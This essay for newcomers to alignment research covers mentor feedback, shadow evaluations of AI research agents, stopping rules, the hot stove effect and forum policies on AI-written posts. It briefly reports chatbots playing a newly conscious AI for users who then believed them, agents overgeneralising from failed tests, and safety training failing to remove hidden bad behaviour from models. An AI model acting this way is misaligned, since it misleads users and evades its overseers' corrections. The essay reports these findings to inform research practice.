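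The AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores. Before the work, the AI ideas averaged 5.4 out of 10 overall and the human ideas averaged 4.6. Afterwards, the averages were 3.4 for the AI ideas and 4.0 for the human ideas. Newer models may propose better ideas, but a newcomer who gets an idea from a language model should be wary if its main strength is that everyone finds it exciting.

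The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it was hard to predict whether they would. Reviewers of the finished papers complained about weak results, missing baselines and high computing costs, problems that the earlier reviewers had hardly mentioned.

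It may help to split up the question "Is this a good idea?" A mentor can say whether anyone would care if the idea worked, and which baseline it would have to beat. But mentors are mostly guessing about whether it will work, and a quick experiment may answer that better than another opinion.

### Graders who have already studied the question

Official reviews of finished work are noisy too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and rerunning the review process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

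Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the questions far better than a typical reviewer does. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage. One of each paper's own authors, who had spent months on the question, graded the agent's work. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. Both graders rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6.

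In the first project, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such alarm could exist. The grader called this a huge leap, but added that he knew from experience that these particular signals don't work. Another reader could have spotted the overgeneralisation, but only someone who had tried the signals could confirm that the failures were real and not caused by a bug. The grader also recognised the agent's alternative method as nearly a copy of existing ones.

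The second project studied ways to control a model's personality by changing its weights. The agent tested whether its changes led to harmful behaviour and saw none. The grader attributed much of this to the agent's small, handmade training sets, because such behaviour is hard to produce even with good ones. Without that comment, the null result would have looked like evidence about the method.

Both graders also said that the agents had started with hypotheses much like the graders' own first attempts. The agents went wrong by dropping their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests, and never changing direction again. A newcomer who sees only the rejection may decide that they are bad at choosing ideas. A grader who has studied the question can tell them that the idea was reasonable and that they gave up on it too early.

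Such graders have their own biases. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. One remarked in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. The study covered only two questions and included no human newcomers, so it shows what this kind of feedback looks like but not how much people learn from it.

A mentor could arrange something similar by giving a newcomer a question that the mentor has already answered but not published, and withholding the answer for two weeks. This takes the mentor little effort and gives the newcomer an unusually well-informed review. It produces no new finding, so it suits practice projects.

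Many newcomers also ask language models for reviews. The agents did this repeatedly, and the AI reviews raised many of the graders' main objections but mixed them in with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so it might reject everything.

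### Work tests as a measure of promise

Some mentors' verdicts decide who gets a place in a research program. To apply for Nanda's mentoring through MATS, candidates spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. Other MATS mentors may use interviews, coding tests or writing samples. Nanda wants to find promising people who lack impressive credentials, and in one cohort five of his eight researchers had little previous experience with interpretability. He warns applicants that his assessment is "super noisy".

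About 32 people then join a five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week sprint in pairs. Nanda chooses about eight of them, largely based on how they did in the sprint, and invites them to spend 12 weeks writing a paper with him. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced that the following round would also take in about 32 people.

There seems to be no published figure for how well these tests predict later research. The nearest evidence comes from hiring, where employers often ask applicants to do a sample of the job. A well-known 1998 review put the correlation between work samples and later job performance at 0.54, the highest of any method it covered. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that such figures were too high. It lowered the estimate for work samples to 0.33 and ranked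 structured interviews highest, at 0.42.

The dispute is about how much to correct for employers turning down people with low scores. The people they hire have more similar scores than the applicants did, which makes a test look less useful than it is. Earlier reviews corrected for this, but about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom the employer had usually chosen on other grounds, so the correction was far too large for those studies. Some critics think the new estimates correct too little, at least for intelligence tests.

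Suppose the figure of 0.33 applied to choosing eight people out of 32, and that ability and test scores both follow a bell curve. About three of the eight best candidates would be chosen, and about five would be rejected. Choosing at random would pick about two of the best eight, and a test with the old figure of 0.54 would pick about four.

Someone who isn't chosen still has about a 20% chance of being among the best eight, down from 25%, so concluding from the rejection that they have no talent for research would be a false lesson. Nanda's experience fits this. In one cohort he helped eight to ten of the people he hadn't chosen to write papers based on their sprints, and five found other mentors in the same programme.

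The figure may not apply well to alignment research. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that work samples generally don't suit jobs where people learn the skills after being hired, as many newcomers to alignment do. The correlation also varies between workplaces. A two-week sprint is a much longer sample than most employers use, which should help, but each result depends partly on the partner.

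### Asking about a decision instead of a result

Most newcomers ask a mentor for feedback by sending a finished write-up. The mentor then sees the result before judging the decisions behind it, and people find results hard to ignore. Supervisors of trainee doctors, for example, were influenced by the outcome when they scored identical mistakes. The best time to ask about a decision is before acting on it, when there is no result to sway anyone. For a decision already made, the newcomer can send what they knew at the time and leave out what happened next.

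A useful request names the options and gives the mentor enough to choose between them. With the steering project, it might read:

> My vector raised the rate at which the model admits doubt from 21% to 32% on new questions. I have two days left. I could try a second model family, or check whether the model now admits doubt mostly on questions it gets wrong. Which would you do first, and how sure are you? What would change your mind?

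Before sending this, the newcomer records their guess at the mentor's answer in their prediction log. Suppose they expect the mentor to choose the second model, but the mentor instead prefers to check the wrong answers, because a vector that makes the model doubt everything would produce the same rise. The newcomer learns a reason that applies to many other experiments, which they would miss if they recorded only that the mentor prefers checking answers. Some models in TASTE made this mistake when they saw examples of the researchers' preferences, and relied on which techniques particular researchers liked.

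The last question in the message can save a lot of work. The review form in the shadow evaluations included a question about what would change the grader's score. The grader of the alarm project suggested testing on more real datasets, but said this wouldn't change his score unless the paper had a genuinely new method. Without that answer, a newcomer could easily spend a week adding datasets.

Before spending weeks of work on a decision, a newcomer would do well to ask a second person who hasn't heard the first answer. If the two advisers disagree, the newcomer should ask each for their reasons. If one of them misread something or didn't know about a paper, that takes minutes to sort out. If they expect different results, a small experiment may settle it, and both can write down a prediction first. If they have different priorities, no experiment will help, and the newcomer has to decide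 whose they share.

Readers of a published post rarely see the decisions behind it, and a forum vote can reflect the topic or the writing as much as the research. Readers' most useful comments point to something the newcomer can check. For example, a conference reviewer's comments led one team to find names with two birthdays in its dataset.

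## Deciding whether to stop, continue or go deeper

On the last day of a sprint, a newcomer has some results, a list of things they didn't get to, and usually a few newer ideas that look more attractive, partly because they haven't been tested yet.

### Rules for leaving

Nanda sets time limits for mini-projects and sprints. In a mini-project, someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem. In a sprint, they should try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously consider another project after two days of this. When the sprint ends, the default is to change project unless the current one is going very well.

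The hourly and daily limits depend on whether the newcomer is learning, while the default at the end of the sprint depends on how promising the project looks, and these criteria can conflict. Suppose a newcomer spends a sprint finding a fault in their scorer, fixing it and getting a clear null result. They never went two days without learning something, but few people would say the project is going very well. Nanda wants them to make a deliberate choice at this point, so they need to know what would justify ignoring the default.

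In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains how to order the work so that a doomed project ends sooner. He used to start with the easy parts. Then he would reach the hard part, hit a fundamental obstacle and have to scrap the whole plan, including everything he had finished. He now starts with the part that would reveal a failure fastest. If a part takes *t* hours and has a probability *p* of working, its failure rate is

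λ = ln(1/*p*) / *t*,

and he does the parts in order from the highest rate to the lowest.

Suppose a newcomer wants a steering vector that makes a model express uncertainty mainly on the questions it gets wrong. The project has three parts that all have to work.

| Part | Hours | Chance it works | Failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a set of 1,000 questions with checked answers | 16 | 90% | 0.007 |
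| Get the steering code running on a larger model | 6 | 80% | 0.037 |
| Find a vector that raises doubt more on wrong answers than on right ones | 4 | 40% | 0.229 |

If failures only show up at the end of each part, a newcomer who works down the table will spend an average of about 24 hours before finishing or hitting a failure, compared with about 11.5 hours working up the table. The chance of success is 29% and a successful project takes 26 hours in either order, so all the time saved comes from projects that fail.

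Fifty questions checked by hand would be enough for a first test of the search for a vector, even though the search seems to need the full question set first. Steinhardt calls this kind of early test de-risking, and recommends doing it for every part of a project before finishing any of them. His example is downloading a few thousand items from a large dataset and reading some of them before setting up the rest.

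He also recommends cheating on one part of the project to measure its ceiling, the best result it could achieve. The newcomer could use the answer key to switch the vector on only when the model is about to be wrong. If even that version isn't useful, a better vector won't help.

The method can't reliably decide which task to do first when their rates are close. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and works 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and works 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end of a task, starting with the easy one saves slightly more time on average. But the formula assumes that a failure can appear at any point, and it ranks the hard task slightly ahead. Steinhardt says that the numbers are made up and that he sorts tasks into rough groups. In the table, each rate is at least five times the one above it, so rough guesses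 are enough to rank the tasks.

Steinhardt is much more cautious about ruling out an approach after a failed experiment. He says that someone who concludes that they tried an approach and it didn't work has tried "0.1% of the possible implementations". When he feels pessimistic after a few failures, he looks for a solid argument that the approach can't work, and often becomes more optimistic if he can't find one. He once spent months on several approaches before realising that they all failed for the same reason, which he could have worked out after a couple of weeks.

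He therefore drops plans quickly but is slow to drop the approach behind them. Before he worked this way, he made little progress for over a year. Afterwards he completed a project every four months on average, though he made other changes too. Sprints come eight or nine times as often as his finished projects did, even though his method was designed to end bad projects early.

### What a quick exit costs

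A researcher who drops every idea after one disappointing sprint will lose the good ones that needed a second or third attempt. Whether this matters depends mostly on how much time and resources another attempt would take.

Suppose 30% of a newcomer's ideas are right, and each attempt at a right idea works a quarter of the time, because the newcomer often picks a bad layer, dataset or measure. The first attempt takes ten working days, mostly for setup. Later attempts reuse the code and take four days each.

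| Attempts before giving up | Ideas that end in success | Average days per idea | Working days per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 10 | 133 |
| 3 | 17% | 17 | 99 |
| 10 | 28% | 39 | 136 |

Three attempts per idea are the best choice here, and ten are about as bad as one. After one failure, the chance that the idea is right drops from 30% to 24%, so a second attempt has a 6% chance of working, compared with 7.5% for a first attempt at a new idea. The second attempt is still worthwhile because it takes less than half as long. If every attempt took ten days, the newcomer would do best to try each idea once.

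These numbers are invented for a case where the second attempt is no better informed than the first. In practice, a newcomer may do much better on the second attempt after finding out why the first failed, but not by just guessing at another setting.

Nanda warns that quick exits also take away practice at getting unstuck. The obvious ideas often run out after about two weeks, so someone who has completed six two-week sprints on six projects has had plenty of practice at starting but little at continuing past that point.

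The exit rule also favours questions that fit into two weeks. A newcomer's prediction log won't show what they miss as a result, because it leaves out projects they never started.

### The hot stove effect

People who drop an idea also stop getting evidence about it, which causes the hot stove effect that Hogarth and colleagues discuss. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that ordinary learning from experience can produce the behaviour that often makes people and organisations look averse to risk or resistant to change, which observers usually attribute to temperament or culture.

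Suppose a method works half the time. A thousand newcomers each plan to use it for ten projects, but drop it as soon as their own failures with it outnumber their successes.

| When they stop using it | Newcomers | Success rate they saw |
|---|---|---|
| After project 1 | 500 | 0% |
| After project 3 | 125 | 33% |
| After project 5, 7 or 9 | 129 | 42% on average |
| Still using it after project 10 | 246 | 65% on average |

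If they each judge the method by their own results, they estimate its success rate at 26% on average, about half the true rate. If everyone had completed all ten projects, the average would be 50%, and as many people would be too optimistic as too pessimistic.

The bias arises because only overestimates get corrected. The 246 who still use the method think too highly of it, but their estimate will fall as they collect more results. The 500 who failed on their first project stopped using it, so they will get no more results, even though half of them would have succeeded on their next project.

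The rule is most likely to eliminate unreliable methods, because a method that occasionally gives an excellent result usually fails before it succeeds, while one that always gives a modest result never triggers the rule. If the most valuable ideas in alignment are long shots, newcomers who follow this rule will drop most of them early.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that people can keep underrating an option even if they don't abandon it but only use it less after a bad result, because a smaller sample corrects a mistake more slowly. A newcomer who still tries steering now and then, but much less than before, will probably go on underrating it.

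Stopping is still the right decision when a newcomer has a better use for the next two weeks, even if it leaves them too pessimistic about the old idea. They learn a false lesson only if they later treat that pessimism as knowledge, for example by telling a friend that steering doesn't work. Other people's results can correct the pessimism if the newcomer reads them and those people didn't stop early too.

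### Switching and focus in scientific careers

Two large studies have examined whether scientists do better when they change direction or when they stay. Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) analysed millions of papers and patents. They measured how far each new paper moved from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work tended to have, a pattern they call the pivot penalty.

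The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version, praised the study's data and breadth but suggested other explanations for its findings, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thought the study neglected the benefits of changing direction, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

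In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied what 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors did just before their best period, or hot streak. For scientists, a hot streak is a run of papers that attract unusually many citations over the following ten years. These runs last 3.7 years on average.

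To find each scientist's topics, the researchers linked papers that shared references and looked for clusters. They then calculated how widely the scientist spread their papers across topics,

H = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln *n*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of papers on topic *i* and *n* is the number of papers. Six papers on one topic score 0, six on six different topics score 1, and two on each of three topics score about 0.61.

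John Fenn, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, worked on many different topics before his hot streak and scored 0.55 for topic variety. During the streak he scored 0.25, because he was concentrating on electrospray ionisation, the work that won him the prize. Across all the scientists, topics were more varied than expected before a hot streak and narrower than expected once it began. The expected values came from the same careers, with the start of the streak moved to a random date.

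When scientists moved from varied work to focused work, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely than usual to begin. This increase is modest. A baseline of 10%, for example, would rise to about 12%. Hot streaks were less likely than usual to begin after a varied period that didn't lead to focus, or at the start of a focused period that didn't follow a varied one.

The result fits Nanda's plan of many short projects followed by a longer one, and it is a warning to anyone who never gets to the longer one. But it doesn't show that focusing causes success. A scientist whose first paper on a topic does unusually well has good reason to write more on it, so the success may have come before the focus. Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage and typical impact, but those controls don't rule this out.

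Neither study measures two-week projects. Both count published papers, so an idea that someone drops after two weeks never enters the data. Liu and colleagues traced scientists' exploration over two-year windows, each about fifty sprints long. Write-ups of a newcomer's sprints on steering, probes and autoencoders might all cite work from the same few conferences and so count as no change of direction. Both studies also judge success by the impact of the work, while a newcomer's first aim is usually to get better at research.

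*Exploit or Explore?*, a study of structural biology labs, comes closer to the right scale. Each project was an attempt to find the three-dimensional shape of one molecule. The data record how the labs divided their effort each day among more than 300,000 projects, and which projects produced a structure. In simulations where the labs stopped exploring uncertain projects, their output and citations fell substantially. This supports spending some effort on uncertain projects, but a newcomer testing a new idea about deception lacks these labs' size, experienced staff and clear definition of success.

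### Tractable problems and hard ones

If people continue with projects that are going well, they tend to settle on questions where it is easy to do well. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this has happened to most of the field.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers who each spend a few months on a well-known research problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for technical work on AI governance. Bob works on debate, where AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters for survival. If the same thing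 happens to hundreds of people, most of the field ends up on easy problems. Wentworth accepts that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones.

He also thinks that individuals flinch from the hard part of a problem. When they can't see how to start within a few seconds, they turn to something easier and justify the choice afterwards. His earlier *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) advised most new researchers to put tackling the field's most important problems above everything else.

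In *abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), tsvibt, who has spent about a decade on the problem, tells people to stay with the fundamental questions for as long as it takes. tsvibt also warns that people who do this will probably get less funding, less mentoring and fewer collaborators, but would rather they openly decided against it than took an easier job and pretended it was the same thing.

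On the other side, a problem nobody can make progress on is a poor use of time, however important it is. One reviewer of Wentworth's post said that much of the behaviour he complains about is correct prioritisation by tractability. Another commenter compared his view to that of the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. When GPT-2 came out, nobody could be sure whether its odd little stories were a step towards general intelligence or a dead end. Wentworth's supporters can answer that some work is plainly too narrow to remain useful after the changes a full solution would bring, and that this work often gets the most attention.

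Another critic objected to Wentworth's account of Alice, arguing that the serious theoretical obstacle she found doesn't rule out every practical solution, and that people often give up on an approach at the first apparent hurdle. If so, Alice has made the same mistake as the newcomer who drops steering after one null result. Although she spent a few months on the project, longer than a sprint, that was a short time for the problem she chose.

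Advice to face the hard problem can also keep newcomers from starting alignment research. One person wrote that it had led them to do nothing, or only loosely related work. After joining a research programme, they saw that productive researchers build on earlier work, run experiments and make small improvements.

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, described the empirical approach in an interview. Sometimes he starts from a problem and looks for a way to make progress on it. At other times he notices that something seems to work, spends a day on experiments, writes them up with a reason why they might matter, and decides whether to continue after colleagues comment. He thinks this works best when there are many easy discoveries to make, for example just after a new generation of models appears.

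A critic called this a recipe for mediocre projects, because it leads to quick, easy work on ideas already being discussed, which someone else would probably have done anyway. Perez replied that several existing research agendas were promising but short of people, so a fast worker could double the good work on one of them. He added that people who think the existing agendas are poor shouldn't follow his approach, and that he also does projects that start from a problem. One of these showed that safety training failed to remove hidden bad behaviour from some models.

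They disagree mainly about whether alignment lacks good ideas or people to test them. A newcomer can't settle that in two weeks, but Perez concedes that following whatever seems to work is less effective for junior researchers unless a mentor can check that the direction makes sense.

Three of Wentworth's trainees, Garrett, Chu and Johannes, tried the more ambitious route. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, they describe dropping two projects in three weeks. They first looked for a general way to turn fuzzy concepts such as roundness into mathematics, hoping to apply it later to concepts such as agency. Wentworth told them it was the best idea he had heard yet, but they soon decided it was a bad one. They then set out to improve information theory, and stopped when a senior researcher asked for a concrete example of how this would help with alignment and they didn't have one.

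They first looked for the single most important problem, which produced hardly any ideas. They now suggest listing several very important problems and working on whichever one offers a good way to get information. This seems sensible for most newcomers, who can't rank the problems reliably but can often tell which ones they could learn something about. Their third project, on how reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, looked likely to produce far more data than the first two. A commenter warned that they still might not be able to tell changes in agency from all the other changes.

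Some quick practice is also possible on hard problems. tsvibt recommends inventing complete plans for safe AI and finding the fundamental reason each one fails, five or ten times as often as feels natural. After a failure, tsvibt advises guessing at a very broad lesson, such as that no plan can work without a certain feature, and then trying to refute it. Steinhardt's warning about the 0.1% still applies, because the lesson is only a guess until someone has tested it.

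On a hard problem, having no result by day ten is weak evidence against continuing. A researcher can learn more by comparing how they would state the question now with how they stated it on day one. If they can name an obstacle they couldn't see before, or explain why two obvious approaches fail, their confusion is probably productive. If the two versions are much the same, the researcher is stuck, and another two weeks of working alone may not help.

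### The last day of a sprint

A newcomer can make the decision in about an hour, ideally before opening the document with their new ideas.

1. Write down what the sprint showed and what it left open, including which explanations of a null result are still possible.
2. Name the single most informative next step, and estimate how many days it would take and how likely it is to work.
3. Make the same estimate for the best new project, including the time to set it up.
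4. Compare the two per day of work, then ask whether either would matter if it worked.
5. Before continuing, set an end date and write down a result that would make you stop.

In the example with repeated attempts, a new idea that gets up to three tries has about a 1% chance of success per day. A second attempt with a 6% chance over four days averages 1.5% per day, so it is worth making. If the newcomer has found out why the first attempt failed, and this doubles the chance, the average rises to 3%. If the second attempt would take ten days and they have no new explanation, the average is only 0.6%, and they should switch projects.

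A null result can justify more work, but often much less than a full sprint.

| Situation after a null result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The positive control failed and the newcomer has since fixed the bug | Rerun the experiment before deciding anything |
| The interval still includes an effect worth having, and data is cheap | Collect more today |
| There is a specific explanation for the failure and a change that would test it | Continue, for as long as that test takes |
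| The question is much clearer than on day one, and the next obstacle has a name | Consider a second sprint, and ask a mentor first |
| The control passed, the interval rules out useful effects and the obvious settings have failed | Change project |
| The only plan is to try a few more things | Change project |

Working code and clean data are reasons to continue, because the next attempt will take less time with them, but the time already spent is not. The two are easy to confuse, and estimating how many days each option would take helps to separate them.

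Someone who has changed projects four or five times in a row should probably give the next reasonable project a second sprint unless there is a clear reason to leave. Even if the project is no better than the others, they will find out what the third and fourth weeks are like, and may notice that they usually leave when they hit the same kind of difficulty.

Anyone who does leave should record why, since "I ruled this out", "I didn't test this enough" and "I found something better" are easy to mix up six months later. It also helps to note what would bring them back:

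> I stopped after one sprint. I tested one layer and one steering strength, with 294 questions per condition, and the control passed. I don't know whether other settings work. The project would be worth another three days if someone steers doubt successfully in a similar model.

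## Deciding what to publish and how to label it

After a sprint, a newcomer has to decide who should see the result, whether they continue the project or change to another. They can keep it in private notes, send it to a few people, post it as preliminary, or spend more time turning it into a paper. Private notes are enough for most practice projects. Each later option can bring more feedback, but it also takes up more of other people's time, and a public claim is hard to take back once others have repeated it.

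### Why post early

The main reason to post early is to get feedback. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers share work, a moderator reads each new user's first submission before it appears. In 2023 the site began publishing rejected submissions, usually with an explanation. The announcement, *[New] Rejected Content Section*, told new users to be less afraid of submitting, because the worst outcome was now a note from a moderator instead of downvotes from many readers. It also advised them to keep a first post short. Two of the standard reasons for rejection were ignoring earlier discussion and not making the main point obvious in the first couple of paragraphs, and newcomers can check their drafts for both.

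A good post can also help its author get a job or a place on a research programme, as BlueDot Impact's examples suggest. This matters most to people with no other credentials.

Posting null results helps because readers can't take account of results they never see. Suppose 20 newcomers separately test the same useless steering vector, with 100 questions per condition. There is a 64% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If one newcomer posts a positive result and the other 19 post nothing, a reader who gave the vector even odds of working will now think it 88% likely to work. If five of the others post their null results, the reader's estimate should fall to about 49%, and if all 19 do, to 0.3%. A null result too weak to be conclusive alone can still help someone who combines several, as long as it reports the sample size and the interval.

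*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that over 85% of published results are positive. It suggests that a human or AI reviewer who has learned only from that literature may not recognise failure well, and that records of failed work would help AI reviewers catch errors. This is plausible but untested.

### What early posting costs

A 2,000-word post takes about eight minutes to read, so 300 readers will together spend about 40 hours on it, half the time the author spent on a two-week sprint. That time is well spent if the post changes what some of them do next.

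Authors may also become attached to a weak claim after defending it in public. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to newcomers. Some people avoid it, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they revised their early results on sparse autoencoders.

People also tend to drop caveats when they repeat claims, even their own. In 2025 a LessWrong moderator wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table put the average at about 8 a day, up from less than one. Eight months later, the moderator recalled the original claim as 15 to 20 a day and left out the correction.

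### What LessWrong's moderators saw

In 2025, many of the authors believed a chatbot had awakened. Their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had led the chatbot into playing a newly conscious AI. The chatbots probably also sent them to LessWrong. When one user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material, every one suggested the site.

By early 2026 there were far fewer of these posts, and moderators were seeing more that looked like interpretability research. A typical author had spent months with ChatGPT on experiments such as disabling part of a model and checking whether some behaviour survived. The author often admitted to having no background in machine learning but seemed to have made a reasonable effort to check the work. The posts sounded plausible at a glance, but usually didn't explain why the experiment was interesting. The moderators disagreed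 about whether a couple of them were legitimate work.

When a reader asked whether the technical work was real, a moderator guessed that the authors might have built and run the code they described. But they then tested the altered model by asking it simple questions in English that didn't really mean anything. The moderator thought that most of these people were earnest but lacked several layers of judgment. They tended to arrive after finishing the work and had little interest in starting over.

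The reader pointed out that such authors might need different kinds of help. An author who correctly finds simple concepts in a model's activations, unaware that academics did the same three years earlier, mainly needs a summary of the field, while someone who pastes a list of numbers into ChatGPT and asks how it feels about them needs some computer science courses first. A moderator can't easily tell these authors apart if a chatbot has made their posts equally fluent.

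AI-written posts may also crowd out learners. One commenter noted that LessWrong had accepted student work below its usual standard because comments motivate students and help them improve. AI-written posts may soon be as good as the students' work, but comments on them are wasted if the author isn't trying to learn. The commenter suggested a separate channel for students.

All of this evidence concerns unsolicited submissions from new users, many of whom had no mentor and had posted on a chatbot's advice, so it doesn't show how good mentored beginners' posts are. Wiryadi's project and the papers from Nanda's sprints show that supervised newcomers can do careful work, but they are hand-picked examples. Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of posts from courses or mentoring programmes. Mentored beginners also use AI heavily, so AI use alone doesn't distinguish the two groups.

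### Rules about AI-written text

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) required people who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The style rule amounted to a ban on AI writing, and moderators enforced it much more consistently on new users than on established ones.

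*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced these rules in 2026. Authors now have to put AI-written text in a marked block or a labelled collapsible section. The requirement covers text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover code, light edits, or facts and arguments that the author found with a model's help. Software rejects posts with too much unmarked AI text, even from established users. A newcomer can therefore have an AI write all the code for an experiment, but must write the explanation or mark it as AI-written.

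The rules treat a post as a kind of testimony. If an author writes that a result surprised them, or that they are confident in a claim, readers assume the author means it and may ask why. If a model chose the words, the author may reread the sentence and find that they don't believe it.

Nanda objected that, as he read the new rules, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as AI-written, including his guide for beginners. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. Moderators replied that light editing of dictated text was fine and that the posts he listed had passed their detector.

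Nanda then asked whether authors could just declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it. A moderator said that people were surprisingly bad at judging this. New users made such declarations every day on posts that were substantially AI-written, and established users got it wrong too, though less often.

The EA Forum, a site about how to do the most good, had a similar problem with voluntary disclosure. Some authors disclosed AI use when they didn't need to, while others claimed to have heavily edited low-effort AI text. Since July 2026, the forum has used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The forum set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label.

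Labels didn't satisfy everyone. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA*, a daily reader of the forum complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them AI-written and most with long, vague titles. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance but said AI posts were crowding them out. Another user, who worked more than 60 hours a week, replied that the choice was often between writing with AI and not posting at all, and asked people to read a post before condemning it.

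### Filtering by quality or by authorship

Critics of these policies argue that forums should judge a post by its quality, whoever or whatever wrote it. One critic said that under LessWrong's rules, people who post automated research must do good work and then also persuade others to read something labelled as AI. The critic also doubted that the problem was large. The site's public log listed only about 12 posts in six months that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing, compared with 507 accepted posts in February 2026 alone.

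But those 12 leave out the automatic rejections, which the critic acknowledged were far more common. In another exchange, a moderator listed 12 AI-written submissions from the previous 12 hours and said there had been others. Even at 12 a day, the site would have received about 340 such posts in February. The list covers only half a day, which may have been unusual, but the critic's count clearly misses most of the AI-written posts.

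The moderator said that skimming and rejecting a dozen such posts took 5 to 15 minutes a day, or 25 to 75 seconds per post. Judging their quality properly would take far longer. If each check took as long as those by Bai and colleagues' reviewers, each day's dozen posts would take 40 hours. Raemon, one of LessWrong's moderators, says that AI lets many people submit work without really checking whether it is true and relevant, so it isn't enough for a particular piece to be true if readers can't rely on the rest.

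Both sides would like to filter by quality, and they disagree mainly about whether that is feasible. Some EA Forum users think votes can do this, because a post that is hard to assess will get few votes and few people will see it. But someone still has to read new posts before they have any votes, and the daily reader had grown tired of doing that. Authorship is a crude substitute for quality and will get cruder as models improve, but for now it is probably the only filter that a small team of volunteers and staff can apply to every post.

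A newcomer can avoid most of this dispute by writing the prose themselves, starting with the first paragraph. If a moderator has only a minute for each post, that paragraph has to explain what the experiment measured and why someone would care about the answer. A newcomer who can't write it may not have a result worth posting yet. A moderator suggested that people whose posts about AI had fallen short do about 16 hours of background reading, then spend four hours thinking seriously about one small question they couldn't already answer.

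### More papers, and less to learn from polish

Scientific publishing faces a similar problem. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers shared before peer review). They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, then compared adopters' output with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted it. Adopters posted about 36% more papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more on a biology server, and 60% more on a social science server.

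Kusumegi and colleagues also measured how complex the writing was, based on the length of sentences and words. Among papers with no sign of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Many good papers take longer to get published than the study allowed, but reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex writing may once have been a sign of careful research, but it no longer is if a model wrote it.

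The figures for output are less secure. The data end in June 2024, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't show that AI caused the increase. Contaldi (2026) also reports that an author who posts three papers in a month has three chances to trigger the detector, so the method tends to date adoption to busy months and finds an increase even when the adoption dates are fake.

Contaldi counted arXiv submissions instead of using AI-text detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, close to the historical rate, so chatbots had no visible effect on volume. This doesn't rule out gains for the people who used them. If one author in five had adopted AI and posted 36% more papers, the total would have risen by only about 7% over several years.

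Growth then accelerated around the turn of 2026, soon after the release of models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above trend. Mathematics papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and about two-thirds of that rise came from an increase in the number of authors. The timing suggests that AI agents were responsible but doesn't prove it. Submissions to arXiv's main categories for AI and language processing, where a lot of alignment research appears, were not above trend, though both categories had already been growing by more than 40% a year.

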